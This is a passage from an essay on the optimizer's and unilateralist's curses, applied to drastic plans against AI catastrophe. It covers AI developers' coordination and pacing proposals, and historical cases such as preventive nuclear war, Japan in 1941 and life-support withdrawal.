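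To illustrate the hierarchical approach, suppose estimates for many similar plans have a standard deviation of 10, and errors alone would produce a standard deviation of 8. The true values then have a standard deviation of 6, since 10² − 8² = 6², and the weight on each estimate is 6²/10², or 36%. If the estimates had a standard deviation of only 8.2, nearly all the differences between them would be error, and the weight would be about 5%. The approach still requires a group of comparable plans and some idea of the size of the errors, and a person with one unprecedented plan may have neither.

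### When the correction leaves the ranking alone

If every plan has the same prior and the same size of error, shrinkage adjusts all the estimates by the same rule, and the best-looking plan stays first. One could then conclude that the optimizer's curse is harmless, since people still make the right choice and are only too hopeful about it. Gelman stresses that the curse is an overoptimistic estimate of value, and that the person choosing isn't making bad decisions.

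This is a good reply for someone who must spend a fixed budget on one of several similar projects. But someone considering a gamble can usually also decline it, so the gamble's value matters as well as its rank. In the example where typical plans are worth −1, every plan has the same prior and the same error, so shrinkage leaves their order unchanged, but it still lowers the estimate for a plan that looks worth +3 to a small loss.

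The errors are seldom equal. A steady plan usually extends something people have done before, while a bold one depends on how governments, companies or machines would react to something new. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrated the difference with ten boxes of gold coins. One was reliably labeled 50. The other nine each contained 45, but their labels could be wrong by up to 19 coins in either direction, and the highest label was 60.

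### Could the correction bury a good plan?

A planner with a sceptical enough prior will reject every bold plan, including one that would have worked. If success is otherwise nearly impossible, rejecting that plan could be the worst mistake. Karnofsky accepted in his GiveWell essay that too strong a prior amounts to ignoring new evidence.

Karnofsky's most striking example shows how severe the correction can be. Suppose a person's actions are typically worth 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and somebody tells them that a certain action is worth X, but the claim is so rough that its standard error is also X. The corrected value is then X/(X² + 1), which falls as the claim grows, from 0.5 when X is 1 to about 0.1 when X is 10 and about 0.01 when X is 100. This is a sensible way to treat a stranger who threatens to harm trillions of people by magic unless you give him $10, which was the case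 Karnofsky had in mind. It is less obviously sensible for a serious proposal in an emergency.

Toby Ord, replying to Karnofsky, agreed that people should adjust estimates towards a prior, but not that the prior is always a normal or log-normal distribution. The choice of distribution matters a great deal for exceptional plans, because a normal distribution with a small standard deviation implies that they almost never occur.

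Suppose that 99 plans in 100 come from a group with an average value of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while one in 100 comes from a group with the same average and a standard deviation of 10. A plan looks worth +10, with a standard error of 2. If we ignored the exceptional group, the corrected value would be 2. If we include it, the corrected value is about 9.4, because an ordinary plan would hardly ever look this good and so the plan almost certainly belongs to the exceptional group. A prior that allows for rare exceptions can therefore leave most of a very good plan's estimated value intact.

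But if the error is 8 instead of 2, an ordinary plan could easily look worth +10 by accident. Ordinary plans are also 99 times as common as exceptional ones, so the corrected value is only about 0.2. Allowing for exceptional plans hardly helps when the evidence is this poor. Anyone who believes they have found an exceptional plan should therefore spend less time disputing the prior and more time reducing the error.

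The opposite mistake is to apply the correction twice. GiveWell multiplies its estimate of the benefits of treating children for parasitic worms by 0.13, because the case for large gains in income rests almost entirely on follow-ups to one experiment. titotal points out that adding a full correction for the optimizer's curse would partly penalize the same lucky result again. Likewise, if hostile questioning has already lowered a plan's estimated chance of rescue from 20% to 5%, that estimate should be reduced less than a 5% that is its author's first guess.

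### Evidence that would narrow the estimate

Averaging independent estimates is the easiest way to reduce the error. Suppose six people separately assess the bold plan, each with an error of 8, and their average is +6. The error of the average is about 3.3, so the corrected value rises from 0.35 to 1.64, just ahead of the steady plan.

This works only if the assessors make different mistakes. If half the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of their errors comes from an assumption they all share, then adding more assessors can never bring the error below about 5.7 or the corrected value above 0.67. Asking six colleagues who learned the same theory of AI from each other may add little to asking one. For this reason, Karnofsky gives more weight to conclusions supported by several lines of analysis that are "as unrelated to one another as possible."

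The Coverage Critic essay gives much the same advice without the formula. Christian Smith's example is insecticide-treated bed nets. Randomized trials find that nets reduce deaths, malaria tends to decline where people receive them, and separate studies support the individual steps, such as the insecticide killing mosquitoes. A plan for surviving advanced AI will rarely have support like that, but its author can at least look for people who would analyse it differently.

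A pilot can reduce the error more than another opinion can. If it cut the error to 2 and the bold plan still looked worth +6, the plan's corrected value would be 3, nearly twice that of the steady plan. Nobody can pilot a whole plan to save humanity, but most plans consist of steps, and people can test some of those. If a plan rests on two assumptions that each have a 30% chance of being true, confirming one can raise its rescue chance from 9% to 30%, and refuting it lowers the chance to zero. The test itself has to be harmless, which rules out some of the most interesting ones. For example, testing a plan to disable rivals' computers on one small rival would alarm all the others.

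The plan that looks best should get the most skeptical testing, because its estimate is the most likely to contain a chance error in its favor. Karnofsky reports that the more GiveWell examined a cost-effectiveness estimate, the more unwarranted optimism it found. If that is also true of drastic plans, their estimates are biased upward, and even the corrected values above, which assume unbiased estimates, are too high.

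Records of similar plans supply the prior, provided that they include plans that failed without attracting attention. A short record can refute only large claims. If a plan's supporters say it has a 40% chance of rescue, 20 comparable attempts would all fail only about once in 27,000 times, so 20 failures would be strong evidence against the claim. But if they claim only a 5% chance, 20 attempts would all fail 36% of the time. It would take about 60 failures in a row to make a 5% chance look doubtful, and few drastic plans have that many precedents.

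## Deciding whether to act alone

More than one person can usually carry out a drastic plan. If none of them needs the others' consent, the plan goes ahead as soon as one of them favours it. This resembles the optimizer's curse, except that it selects the person who judges a plan most favourably, rather than the plan that looks best.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. One of their examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have done this in the mid-nineteenth century, and in 1859 a grazier called Thomas Austin did. He imported a dozen or two from England, reportedly saying that a few rabbits could do little harm and would provide some hunting. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

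### Why numbers matter

In the model, N people each want to act only if the act would do more good than harm. Nobody knows its true value. Each person sees that value plus a random error, and the errors are independent and average out to zero. Suppose the act is harmful and each person has a chance q of mistakenly thinking it is good. Each then holds back with probability 1 − q, and all of them hold back with probability (1 − q)^N. The chance that somebody acts is therefore

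1 − (1 − q)^N

If the act's true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, q, the chance that any one person acts, is about 16%. The chance that somebody acts is about 50% with four people, 58% with five and 97% with twenty, even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased. As the group grows, the average estimate gets more accurate, but the highest estimate, which determines whether anyone acts, gets less accurate.

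Pessimism about survival fits the model well. Suppose that in the running gamble the true p is 30%, so gambling would lower the chance of survival by 11.5 percentage points. Suppose also that people's estimates of p scatter around the truth in log odds, with a standard deviation of 1 (using natural logarithms). About two thirds of them will put p between 14% and 54%, so they are reasonable people who are roughly right. Each still has a 7% chance of estimating p below the 9.1% break-even point.

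| People who could act | Typical lowest estimate of p | Chance that somebody gambles | Average loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 7% | 0.8 |
| 5 | 12% | 31% | 3.6 |
| 20 | 6% | 78% | 9.0 |
| 100 | 3% | over 99.9% | 11.5 |

With twenty people, the gamble will probably go ahead even though 93% of such people would refuse it. The example assumes they all agree about the chances of rescue and damage. If they made independent errors about those too, someone would be even more likely to act.

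The person who acts is also likely to be one of the worse forecasters. Someone whose errors have a standard deviation of 2 has a 23% chance of making an estimate below the break-even point, compared with less than 0.2% for someone whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. Meditations on Digital Minds' *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about campaigning for the welfare of AI systems, adds that error-prone people will probably also carry out the plan badly, and that people tend to overrate their own ideas.

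Requiring one ally is only a limited safeguard. The chance that the gamble goes ahead is still 43% if two of the twenty must favour it, and 17% if three must. A pessimist who finds a colleague who agrees has therefore not learned very much, especially if they had to look for one.

### Three ways to hold back

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who mean well and could act alone should become less willing to do so, until the group can be expected to act about as often as it should. They describe three ways to do this.

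People can share their evidence and reasoning before anybody acts. In an example from Meditations on Digital Minds, ten organizations each have a 10% chance of misjudging a harmful initiative, so there is a 65% chance that at least one goes ahead. If criticism from inside and outside cut each organization's error rate to 3%, the chance that at least one goes ahead would fall to 26%. But the people involved may not know about each other, and they may still disagree after talking. Sometimes sharing the information is itself dangerous, as when scientists discover something that could become a weapon.

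People who can't confer with each other can still correct their estimates, as careful bidders do at auctions. The highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth, so a careful bidder offers only what they would think it was worth if they learned that everyone else had valued it less. Someone considering a gamble can likewise ask what they would believe if they learned that nobody else was willing to take it, because that is the only case in which their choice matters.

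Learning that someone else declined to act can change an estimate a great deal. Suppose p is either 2% or 30%, with each initially equally likely, and a person estimates it at 5%. Given that estimate, there is an 85% chance that p is 2%, and the gamble gains 1.6 points on average. Now suppose one other person, equally good at forecasting, independently considered the same question and declined to act. That would happen 93% of the time if p is 30%, but only about 6% of the time if p is 2%. The chance that p is 2% drops to 26%, and the gamble now loses 7.5 points on average.

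However, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* explains that if everybody reasons this way, they will all hold back regardless of their private impressions. Nobody's silence is then evidence of anything, so each person has a reason to trust their own judgement again. The game-theoretic solution is for people with a favourable impression to act only some of the time. In the essay's example, 15 people have impressions that are right 75% of the time, and each of them should act on a favourable one with a probability of about 15%. By the essay's formulas, a harmful act then happens about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if they all followed their impressions and about 2% if they took a vote. The essay concludes that the curse depends on people being naive. Bostrom and colleagues had largely acknowledged this, but they doubted that real people could do the calculation.

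A stricter fixed limit is easier to follow. If each of the twenty people gambled only when their own estimate of p was below about 2.9%, instead of 9.1%, the chance that at least one of them would gamble mistakenly would fall from 78% to 7%, the same as for one person using the 9.1% limit. If the pessimists were right and p were really 2%, about two thirds of the twenty would still have estimates below 2.9%, so somebody would almost certainly act. But the stricter limit does harm if only one person is in a position to gamble, because that person would hold back from a good gamble about a third of the time.

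The remaining way is to let the group decide while keeping one's own opinion, which Bostrom and colleagues describe as "comply in action, defy in thought". Almost any rule that takes the decision away from the most enthusiastic person would help. Bostrom and colleagues show that even letting the tallest person decide works fairly well. More realistic options are to follow existing laws and customs, to hold a majority vote, or to act only if one thinks a majority would approve. In the twenty-person example, the chance that a majority would wrongly favour the gamble is less than one in ten million.

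A pessimist can use existing survey data to hold the imaginary vote without asking anyone. In a December 2024 survey of AI researchers, at most about 14% put the risk high enough to favour the gamble in the running example, so the gamble would have lost by a wide margin.

However, the result can depend on who gets a vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act leaves out people who thought the act was a bad idea and so never acquired the means to do it. A vote among AI companies about whether to build a dangerous system would have this problem, since many of the people most opposed to building it never founded an AI company.

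### What people do in experiments

Few people seem to make these corrections unprompted. In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges. Those who could trigger an event shared a goal but had different information. They often triggered the event when it looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more, and overall they triggered it too often.

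In one experiment, groups played a game with two boxes, one of which held a prize. The group opened box A unless at least one member insisted on box B. Each member received a private hint, along with the probability that it was correct, and chose how reliable a hint for box B had to be before they would insist. Baldava, in *Unilateralist*, simulated the game using an approximate fit to the players' choices. In that fit, players hardly adjusted for the size of the group. They wanted a hint that was about 76% reliable in groups of three, which was very close to the best strategy, and about 77% reliable in groups of 40, where the best strategy was to wait for about 96%.

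Lewis and colleagues also found that people sometimes held back from triggering events that looked desirable because they disliked being solely responsible for a bad result. This reluctance reduced the excess of unilateral action when few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. That may be somewhat reassuring about plans to save humanity, where the stakes are extremely high. But a person convinced that everyone will die anyway may not feel much responsibility for making things worse.

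*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* cites a 2003 study by Hendricks and colleagues, which found that firms bidding in federal auctions corrected impressively well for the equivalent problem. But those firms bid repeatedly and lost money when they got it wrong, and nobody gets that kind of practice in preventing extinction.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Real people's errors are correlated, particularly if they have read the same books about AI, so adding people raises the risk by less than it would if their errors were independent. If half the variance in the twenty people's errors comes from an assumption they all share, the chance that at least one of them gambles falls from 78% to 43%. If their errors are identical, the chance is 7%, the same as for one person.

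But shared errors also make agreement less reassuring, whether people vote or average their estimates. If half the variance in their errors is shared, the chance that a majority wrongly favours the gamble rises from less than one in ten million to about 2%.

This applies to the cautious majority as well. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* imagines a population in which 90% of people take their opinions on a topic from one guru. Following the guru's advice would look like following the group, although only one person had thought about the question. The commenter worries that pressure to conform discourages the independent thinking that gives agreement its value, and suggests that people "think unilaterally, act multilaterally". This is close to the advice of Bostrom and colleagues, who wanted people to defer in their actions but not their beliefs.

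### Is acting alone mostly good?

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that societies often have the problem under control. The curse seems to imply that some city will eventually start cooling the whole planet with sulphates, since many cities could afford it. Armstrong finds this very unlikely, because such international problems usually go through long, tedious negotiations. Institutions sometimes benefit from individual overconfidence. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should normally pass it on, because later testing exists to find those side effects. Most entrepreneurs are too hopeful about their own companies, but the economy needs people to try starting them.

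If institutions stopped nine in ten attempts at the gamble in the running example, the chance that one of the twenty people succeeded would fall from 78% to 14%. But Armstrong says the curse matters most for small chances of extreme harm, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he gives future AI as an example of all three. His objection therefore helps little with risks of catastrophe, though it is reassuring about most of life.

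*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further and argues that the benefits of acting alone far outweigh the harms in most areas. It lists people who did a great deal of good this way, including Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis. It also quotes a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that, looking back over history, "it is not at all clear" that following their principle would have made things better. In an earlier version of their paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas admitted that the principle could imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and called this embarrassing.

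They replied that successful rebels may be more memorable than failed ones, and that people in the past may have been much too deferential, in which case the curse happened to push them in the right direction. The 2013 paper compares removing only one of two opposing biases to wearing a new boot on one foot and an old moccasin on the other. The essay answers that the pressure to conform is still strong, since dissenters continue to lose funding, jobs and sometimes their freedom. If so, a general rule of conformity could indeed do harm.

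The 2013 paper also suggests that humanity may have been lucky. If many innovators were in effect making the same bet, that science would turn out well, then centuries of success count as one win rather than thousands. This reply is uncomfortable because one could use it to dismiss almost any historical record. It is more convincing for technologies that could destroy humanity, because if someone acting alone had caused that outcome, no historian would be left to record it.

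I think the essay's examples are less damaging to the model than they look, because the model assumes that everyone wants the same thing, and the people who disagreed with the hero may have wanted something different.

Tubman's opponents were not fellow altruists who had slightly underestimated the value of freeing slaves. A commenter on the essay makes the same point about Galileo and Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Many of the officials who chose not to leak them were involved in what the papers revealed. Someone planning a gamble to prevent AI catastrophe is more often overruling people who also want humanity to survive, so their refusal is better evidence that the plan is bad.

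### When one person can block a good plan

The same arithmetic works against good plans if any one person can stop them. Bostrom and colleagues mention the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. They also mention the Norse myth in which the god Baldr could return from the dead only if everything in the world wept for him, and he stayed dead because one giantess refused.

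If the pessimists are right and p is 2%, the gamble in the running example would gain 3.9 points. If any of the twenty people could veto it, there is a 68% chance that somebody would, for an average loss of 2.7 points. A pessimist can therefore fairly object to requiring everyone's consent.

But the principle of conformity doesn't require it. Under that principle, people who could block a plan alone should become less willing to do so, as should people who could carry one out alone. A majority vote protects against both mistakes. If their errors were independent, the twenty people would almost always approve the gamble at p = 2% and reject it at p = 30%.

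### AI developers and the problem of going first

Any one developer can build a dangerous AI system, so whether one gets built depends on the most optimistic developer. A joint slowdown works only if nearly all developers take part, so the least willing one can prevent it. If each of five developers independently had an 80% chance of agreeing to slow down, there would be only a 33% chance that all five agreed.

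Anthropic gave this kind of reason for changing its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks from its systems. It had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The appendix was still in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

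According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic argues in its new policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports another reason for the change, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had reached certain levels of capability, because reaching them would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. Critics in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that Anthropic had made an unconditional promise conditional, and that it could have written the promise that way from the start.

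Anthropic's argument is sound if its rivals will go ahead whatever it does, but weaker if they are still deciding. Suppose five developers are considering a harmful system, and each has a 16% chance of misjudging it, as in the earlier example. If one of them builds it on the assumption that somebody else will, the system is certain to be built. If that developer refuses, the chance that any of the other four builds it is about 50%. Several companies can also each believe that they must stay ahead of their rivals because they are the most careful, though at most one of them can be right about that.

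The physicist Joseph Rotblat had to make a similar guess about rivals. In 1939 he realized that uranium could make an extremely powerful bomb, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on one, so he told colleagues, which started Britain's bomb project. Bostrom and colleagues report that he later concluded he had overestimated the German threat, though they think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong to act.

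The proposals made since July 2026 are meant to remove the need for anyone to go first. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research, but did not ask for a pause. The signatories disagreed on many points. One from Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to reacting in panic during a crisis.

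On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, getting companies in democracies to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and then seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* notes that in 2023, when models were much less capable, he had seen little sense in slowing down. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support, but President Trump dismissed the concerns, as TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* reported.

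Amodei went further on 30 November. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and that he called for federal law because voluntary measures were not enough. He wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own. OpenAI responded the same day by proposing a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which would rise as safety methods improve. In early December these joint limits were still proposals.

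Anthropic's delay doesn't depend on its rivals doing the same, so the company has acted first, though only in a small way. Amodei said that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. The delay is also easy to reverse, which makes a mistake less harmful than in most gambles. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company can check either the original or the new date, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough to resume. Because rivals can't verify the delay, they are unlikely to match it.

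Joint action has its own dangers. In their 2013 paper, Bostrom and colleagues warned that conformity can strengthen groups that are already powerful, using a cartel of mafia bosses as their example. AI companies that agree to slow down may break competition law, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether they could do so legally, according to the article's Chinese edition, UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. A law would solve that problem, but critics suspect the leading companies of wanting rules that keep out smaller competitors. Letting people outside the industry help set the limits would reduce this risk and also give a say to those who never wanted to build such systems.

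Anyone considering a drastic plan of their own has to account for these proposals when estimating p, even if the proposals seem unlikely to succeed. Suppose a pessimist puts the chance of avoiding catastrophe at 5% without joint limits and 40% with them. The gamble in the running example is then bad if the limits have more than about a 12% chance of coming into force.

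## Testing the method on past decisions made in fear of disaster

Governments and doctors often have to act on forecasts of disaster, and some of those decisions are now old enough to examine. People argued longest over the American decision not to attack the Soviet Union before it could build up a stock of nuclear weapons.

### Preventive nuclear war

Until August 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs. Some people expected a nuclear war once both sides had them, and concluded that America should fight while it was ahead. The historian Marc Trachtenberg called the American lead a "wasting asset" because it lost value every year.

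The most quoted line comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who is supposed to have said in 1950 that if others wanted to bomb the Russians tomorrow, he would ask why not today, and if they said five o'clock, why not one. The remark first appeared in print seven years later, in a magazine obituary. It probably reflects his view, since he was openly militant, but it includes no probabilities or reasons. The evidence against the physicist Leo Szilard, who is sometimes listed with him, is much thinner. Szilard wrote during the war that it would be necessary to control all deposits of bomb material, by force if need be, which could have meant ordinary troops.

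Bertrand Russell left a clearer record of what he feared. Lecturing in Amsterdam in October 1947, he expected the Soviet Union to make demands once it had a store of atomic bombs. According to *Western Europe Faces Grim Destruction if War Comes*, a newspaper report of the time, a war after that point would finish Western Europe, except as a site for a few military outposts.

Scholars dispute what Russell wanted to do about it. Perkins, in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, concluded that he publicly supported a form of preventive war. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?*, answered that Russell proposed only a threat of war, meant to keep the peace. In his reply, Perkins essentially agreed about the facts. On his account, Russell held that the West ought to fight unless the Soviet Union accepted, under threat of war, international control of atomic energy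 and armaments. Asked in a 1959 BBC interview whether he had advocated a preventive war, Russell said it was "entirely true" and that he did not repent of it (The Spectator, 1996). Blitz thinks Russell was misdescribing his own earlier position, so the interview may be unreliable evidence of what he had proposed.

Attacking and threatening to attack give very different results in the calculation, but first we have to define success. If success means that nobody fights a nuclear war, a preventive nuclear war can't achieve it, so no forecast, however grim, could justify one. Its supporters must have meant something else by success, such as avoiding a later war in which both sides had large arsenals, or anything equally bad.

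Suppose, then, that attacking would rescue 30% of the situations that were heading for such a war, and would wreck 80% of those that would have stayed peaceful. The attack breaks even when the baseline chance of success is 0.3/1.1, or about 27%. Now suppose the West only threatens to attack, the Soviet leaders give in 40% of the time, and giving in always leads to a good outcome. If the West carries out the threat whenever they refuse, the rescue chance rises to 58% and the damage chance falls to 48%. The break-even point is then about 55%. Somebody who put the chance of lasting peace at 40% should have supported the threat and opposed the attack, which is roughly the position that Blitz and Perkins ascribe to Russell. (The 40% is doing a lot of work here, and nobody knew how Stalin would respond to an ultimatum.)

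Some officers attached fewer conditions. In 1950 Major General Orville Anderson, who ran the Air War College, told a reporter that if he got the order he could break up Russia's five "A-bomb nests" in a week. He thought he could explain to Christ that he had saved civilization. History News Network's *Quote of the Day* (2006) takes the quotation from Record's *Nuclear Deterrence, Preventive War, and Counterproliferation* (2004).

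### Why the government refused

The Air Force suspended Anderson, and the government never gave the order. Historians disagree about how close it came to considering preventive war. According to *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper on American strategy, the government never seriously considered it, mainly because of a strong moral aversion to starting wars, and partly because of the diplomat George Kennan's view that Stalin was much less adventurous than Hitler. An article on the history site Bunk likewise argues that the leading policymakers of the Cold War thought preventive war fundamentally un-American.

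*Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) found that the idea of preventive war was widespread and influenced military planning, but that leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans were not supposed to strike first. Trachtenberg also thinks the impulse was much stronger than most scholars realized. In *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1* (Jervis, Betts and colleagues, 2012), Betts praises Trachtenberg for admitting that his research had changed his mind about this. But Betts complains that Trachtenberg explains the temptation of preventive war more forcefully than why its drawbacks outweigh it. Betts also wants a sharper line between preventive war and pre-emption, a strike against an enemy who is about to attack.

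In September 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that an endless arms race might force them to consider whether their duty to future generations required starting a war at the best moment. By early 1955, his administration's official policy ruled out preventive war.

There was also the practical objection that the attack might not work. According to the historian Holloway, a committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported in May 1949 that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. Officials repeated the point a year later in NSC-68, the secret policy review reprinted in Air Force Magazine's *NSC-68* (2004). They thought Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia after an American attack, and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. They recommended a rapid military build-up instead.

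If this lowers the rescue chance in the example from 30% to 10%, the break-even point falls from 27% to 11%. A person who gave peace a 20% chance would then have to switch from supporting the plan to opposing it, even though they were no more hopeful about the Russians. So we can learn little from the refusal about what officials thought of the forecast. They could have believed that war was very likely and still refused because the plan was too weak or because they thought it was wrong.

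The forecasters were more accurate than the usual account suggests. *Excerpts from NSC-68* gives a forecast of 10 to 20 Soviet atomic bombs by mid-1950 and 200 by mid-1954, and later estimates for 1954 are only somewhat lower. Russell was also right about demands, since the two sides went through several crises over West Berlin. The pessimists went wrong in the last step of their reasoning, the only one for which they had no precedents, where they expected a hostile and well-armed Soviet Union to lead to nuclear war.

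Russell's later career also counts against the idea that there was nothing left to lose. He changed his mind after the Soviet Union developed the hydrogen bomb, and then campaigned for nuclear disarmament. The easiest time to act had passed, and by his earlier reasoning the outlook should have been terrible, but he evidently found other ways forward worth working for. A person weighing a last chance could ask what they would do the day after missing it, because if they can think of something useful, their p is not zero.

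### Snow's certainty

In 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow, who had been a scientist and then a British government official for 20 years, gave scientists a blunter forecast in *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*. He said that a dozen or more states could build nuclear weapons within about six years, and that if enough states made enough of them, some would explode through accident, folly or madness. He called it a certainty that, without an agreement to stop nuclear tests, China and several other states would have stocks of bombs within six years and some bombs would go off within ten.

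Snow used the forecast to defend limits on nuclear arms, starting with a test ban, which was a much milder policy than war. He admitted that these limits carried risks, but argued that the risks were finite and that "between a risk and a certainty, a sane man does not hesitate."

No nuclear weapon went off in the way he feared by 1970, and none has since. His forecast never applied if the agreement he asked for was the 1963 treaty, in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing everywhere except underground. But underground tests and the arms race both continued, and if the treaty therefore doesn't count, the forecast failed. China tested its first bomb in 1964, within his six years, but "several other states" did not follow it in that time.

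Snow's argument is more dangerous than his proposal because it sets p, the baseline chance of success, at zero, which would justify almost any plan. General Anderson could have used the same sentence about risks and certainties to greatly strengthen the case for a war. Snow didn't need to claim that disaster was certain to justify a test ban. If a ban had a 5% chance of turning failure into success and a 2% chance of doing the reverse, it would be worth having whenever p was below 71%, so a forecast of even a 30% chance of disaster would have been enough.

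### Japan in 1941

The opening comparison between gambling and risky surgery has an unhappy precedent. In the summer of 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets and cut off its oil. Japan had perhaps two years' worth in storage. Its leaders expected that once the oil ran out, their navy would be unable to fight and they would have to accept American terms, including withdrawal from China.

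Admiral Osami Nagano, the chief of the Naval General Staff, explained the choice to Emperor Hirohito in early September. According to the memoirs of the prime minister, Fumimaro Konoe, Nagano compared Japan to a gravely ill patient who would gradually decline without an operation. The operation would be extremely dangerous but offered some hope. Nagano had told the emperor in July that he wasn't sure Japan could win. In August, a group of young officials at a government institute had simulated the war and concluded that Japan would lose.

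Japan attacked in December. By 1945 about three million Japanese were dead, along with many more people in the countries Japan had invaded, and the empire was gone. A reasonable gamble can fail, so the outcome doesn't by itself show that the decision was bad. The better criticism is that Nagano's comparison obscured what he meant by failure. His patient would die without the operation, whereas Japan, without the attack, would have lost its conquests and its standing as a great power but survived as a country.

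Suppose the war had a 20% chance of saving a Japan that was otherwise going to fail, and was nearly certain to ruin a Japan that was otherwise going to succeed. The war was then worth the risk only if Japan's chance of success without it was below about 17%. If success meant keeping the empire in China, the chance may well have been that low, and the gamble looks defensible by that standard. The chance was surely far higher if success meant being a secure and independent country. Japan lost its whole empire in 1945 and was still rich within a generation, although it owed part of that wealth to an American alliance nobody could have foreseen in 1941.

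Historians disagree about how much of a choice Japan had. Trachtenberg argues that Franklin Roosevelt deliberately provoked an unnecessary war with Japan to get the United States into a necessary one with Germany. If so, Japanese leaders had more reason to give up on negotiation than most accounts suggest. In the roundtable by Jervis and colleagues, Betts finds this argument hard to accept. Even if Trachtenberg is right, Roosevelt would have had far fewer grounds for provoking Japan if it had given up its conquests.

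### Germany in 1914

German leaders before the First World War feared Russia's growth. In the spring of 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, told the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years and that Germany would then be unable to cope. By Jagow's later account, Moltke wanted a preventive war while Germany still had some chance of winning. In July the government encouraged Austria-Hungary to attack Serbia, knowing that Russia might enter the war.

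Historians still argue about why Germany's leaders risked war in 1914. Fritz Fischer held that they wanted a war to make Germany the dominant power in Europe, in which case their fear of Russia was partly a pretext. Others think they took a calculated risk and hoped Russia would back down, and still others blame several governments. Germany's leaders had forecast that Russia would grow stronger and then attack. Russia was rearming quickly, and planned to finish in about 1917. But nobody can say whether a stronger Russia would have attacked, because by 1917 the war that Germany's leaders had helped start had brought down the Russian monarchy.

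### When acting on a forecast hides the error

Hospitals have the same problem, though they keep far better records. After a severe brain injury, doctors and families often decide within days whether to continue life support. If the prognosis is bad enough, they withdraw it, the patient dies, and the death seems to confirm the prognosis. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* gives the example of a 62-year-old in a coma after a cardiac arrest. His family and physician reasonably decide to let him die, so nobody will ever find out if the prognosis was mistaken.

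Such decisions withdraw care rather than gamble on a drastic treatment, so they can't show whether desperate plans work. They are useful here only because they show how careful people with plenty of data can keep making an error for years.

Becker and colleagues (2001), in *Withdrawal of support in intracerebral hemorrhage may lead to self-fulfilling prophecies*, followed 87 consecutive patients with bleeding in the upper part of the brain. Thirty died, 23 of them after doctors withdrew support. In a statistical model built to predict outcomes, no other variable added predictive value once withdrawal of support was included. Their survey of neurologists and neurosurgeons also suggested that practitioners tend to be too pessimistic about what they see on admission.

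The study was small, and doctors withdraw support from the patients who seem worst off. Withdrawal is therefore partly a proxy for severity, which could be why the other variables stopped mattering. We can also infer little from the death rate about how many patients would have died with full treatment. The records are consistent with any mortality from 8%, if all 23 patients would have lived, to 34%, if all of them would have died anyway.

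Doctors who underestimate the chance of recovery can produce data that seem to prove them right. Suppose 20 in every 100 patients with some injury would recover if treated, but doctors expect nearly all 100 to die and treat only 20, chosen without knowing who would recover. About four will recover. Later doctors will read that the recovery rate is 4% and have even less reason to treat anyone. Harvard Gazette's *Brain injured patients may be taken off life support too soon* (2024) describes this loop in its account of a study that used data on 1,392 patients at 18 American trauma centres.

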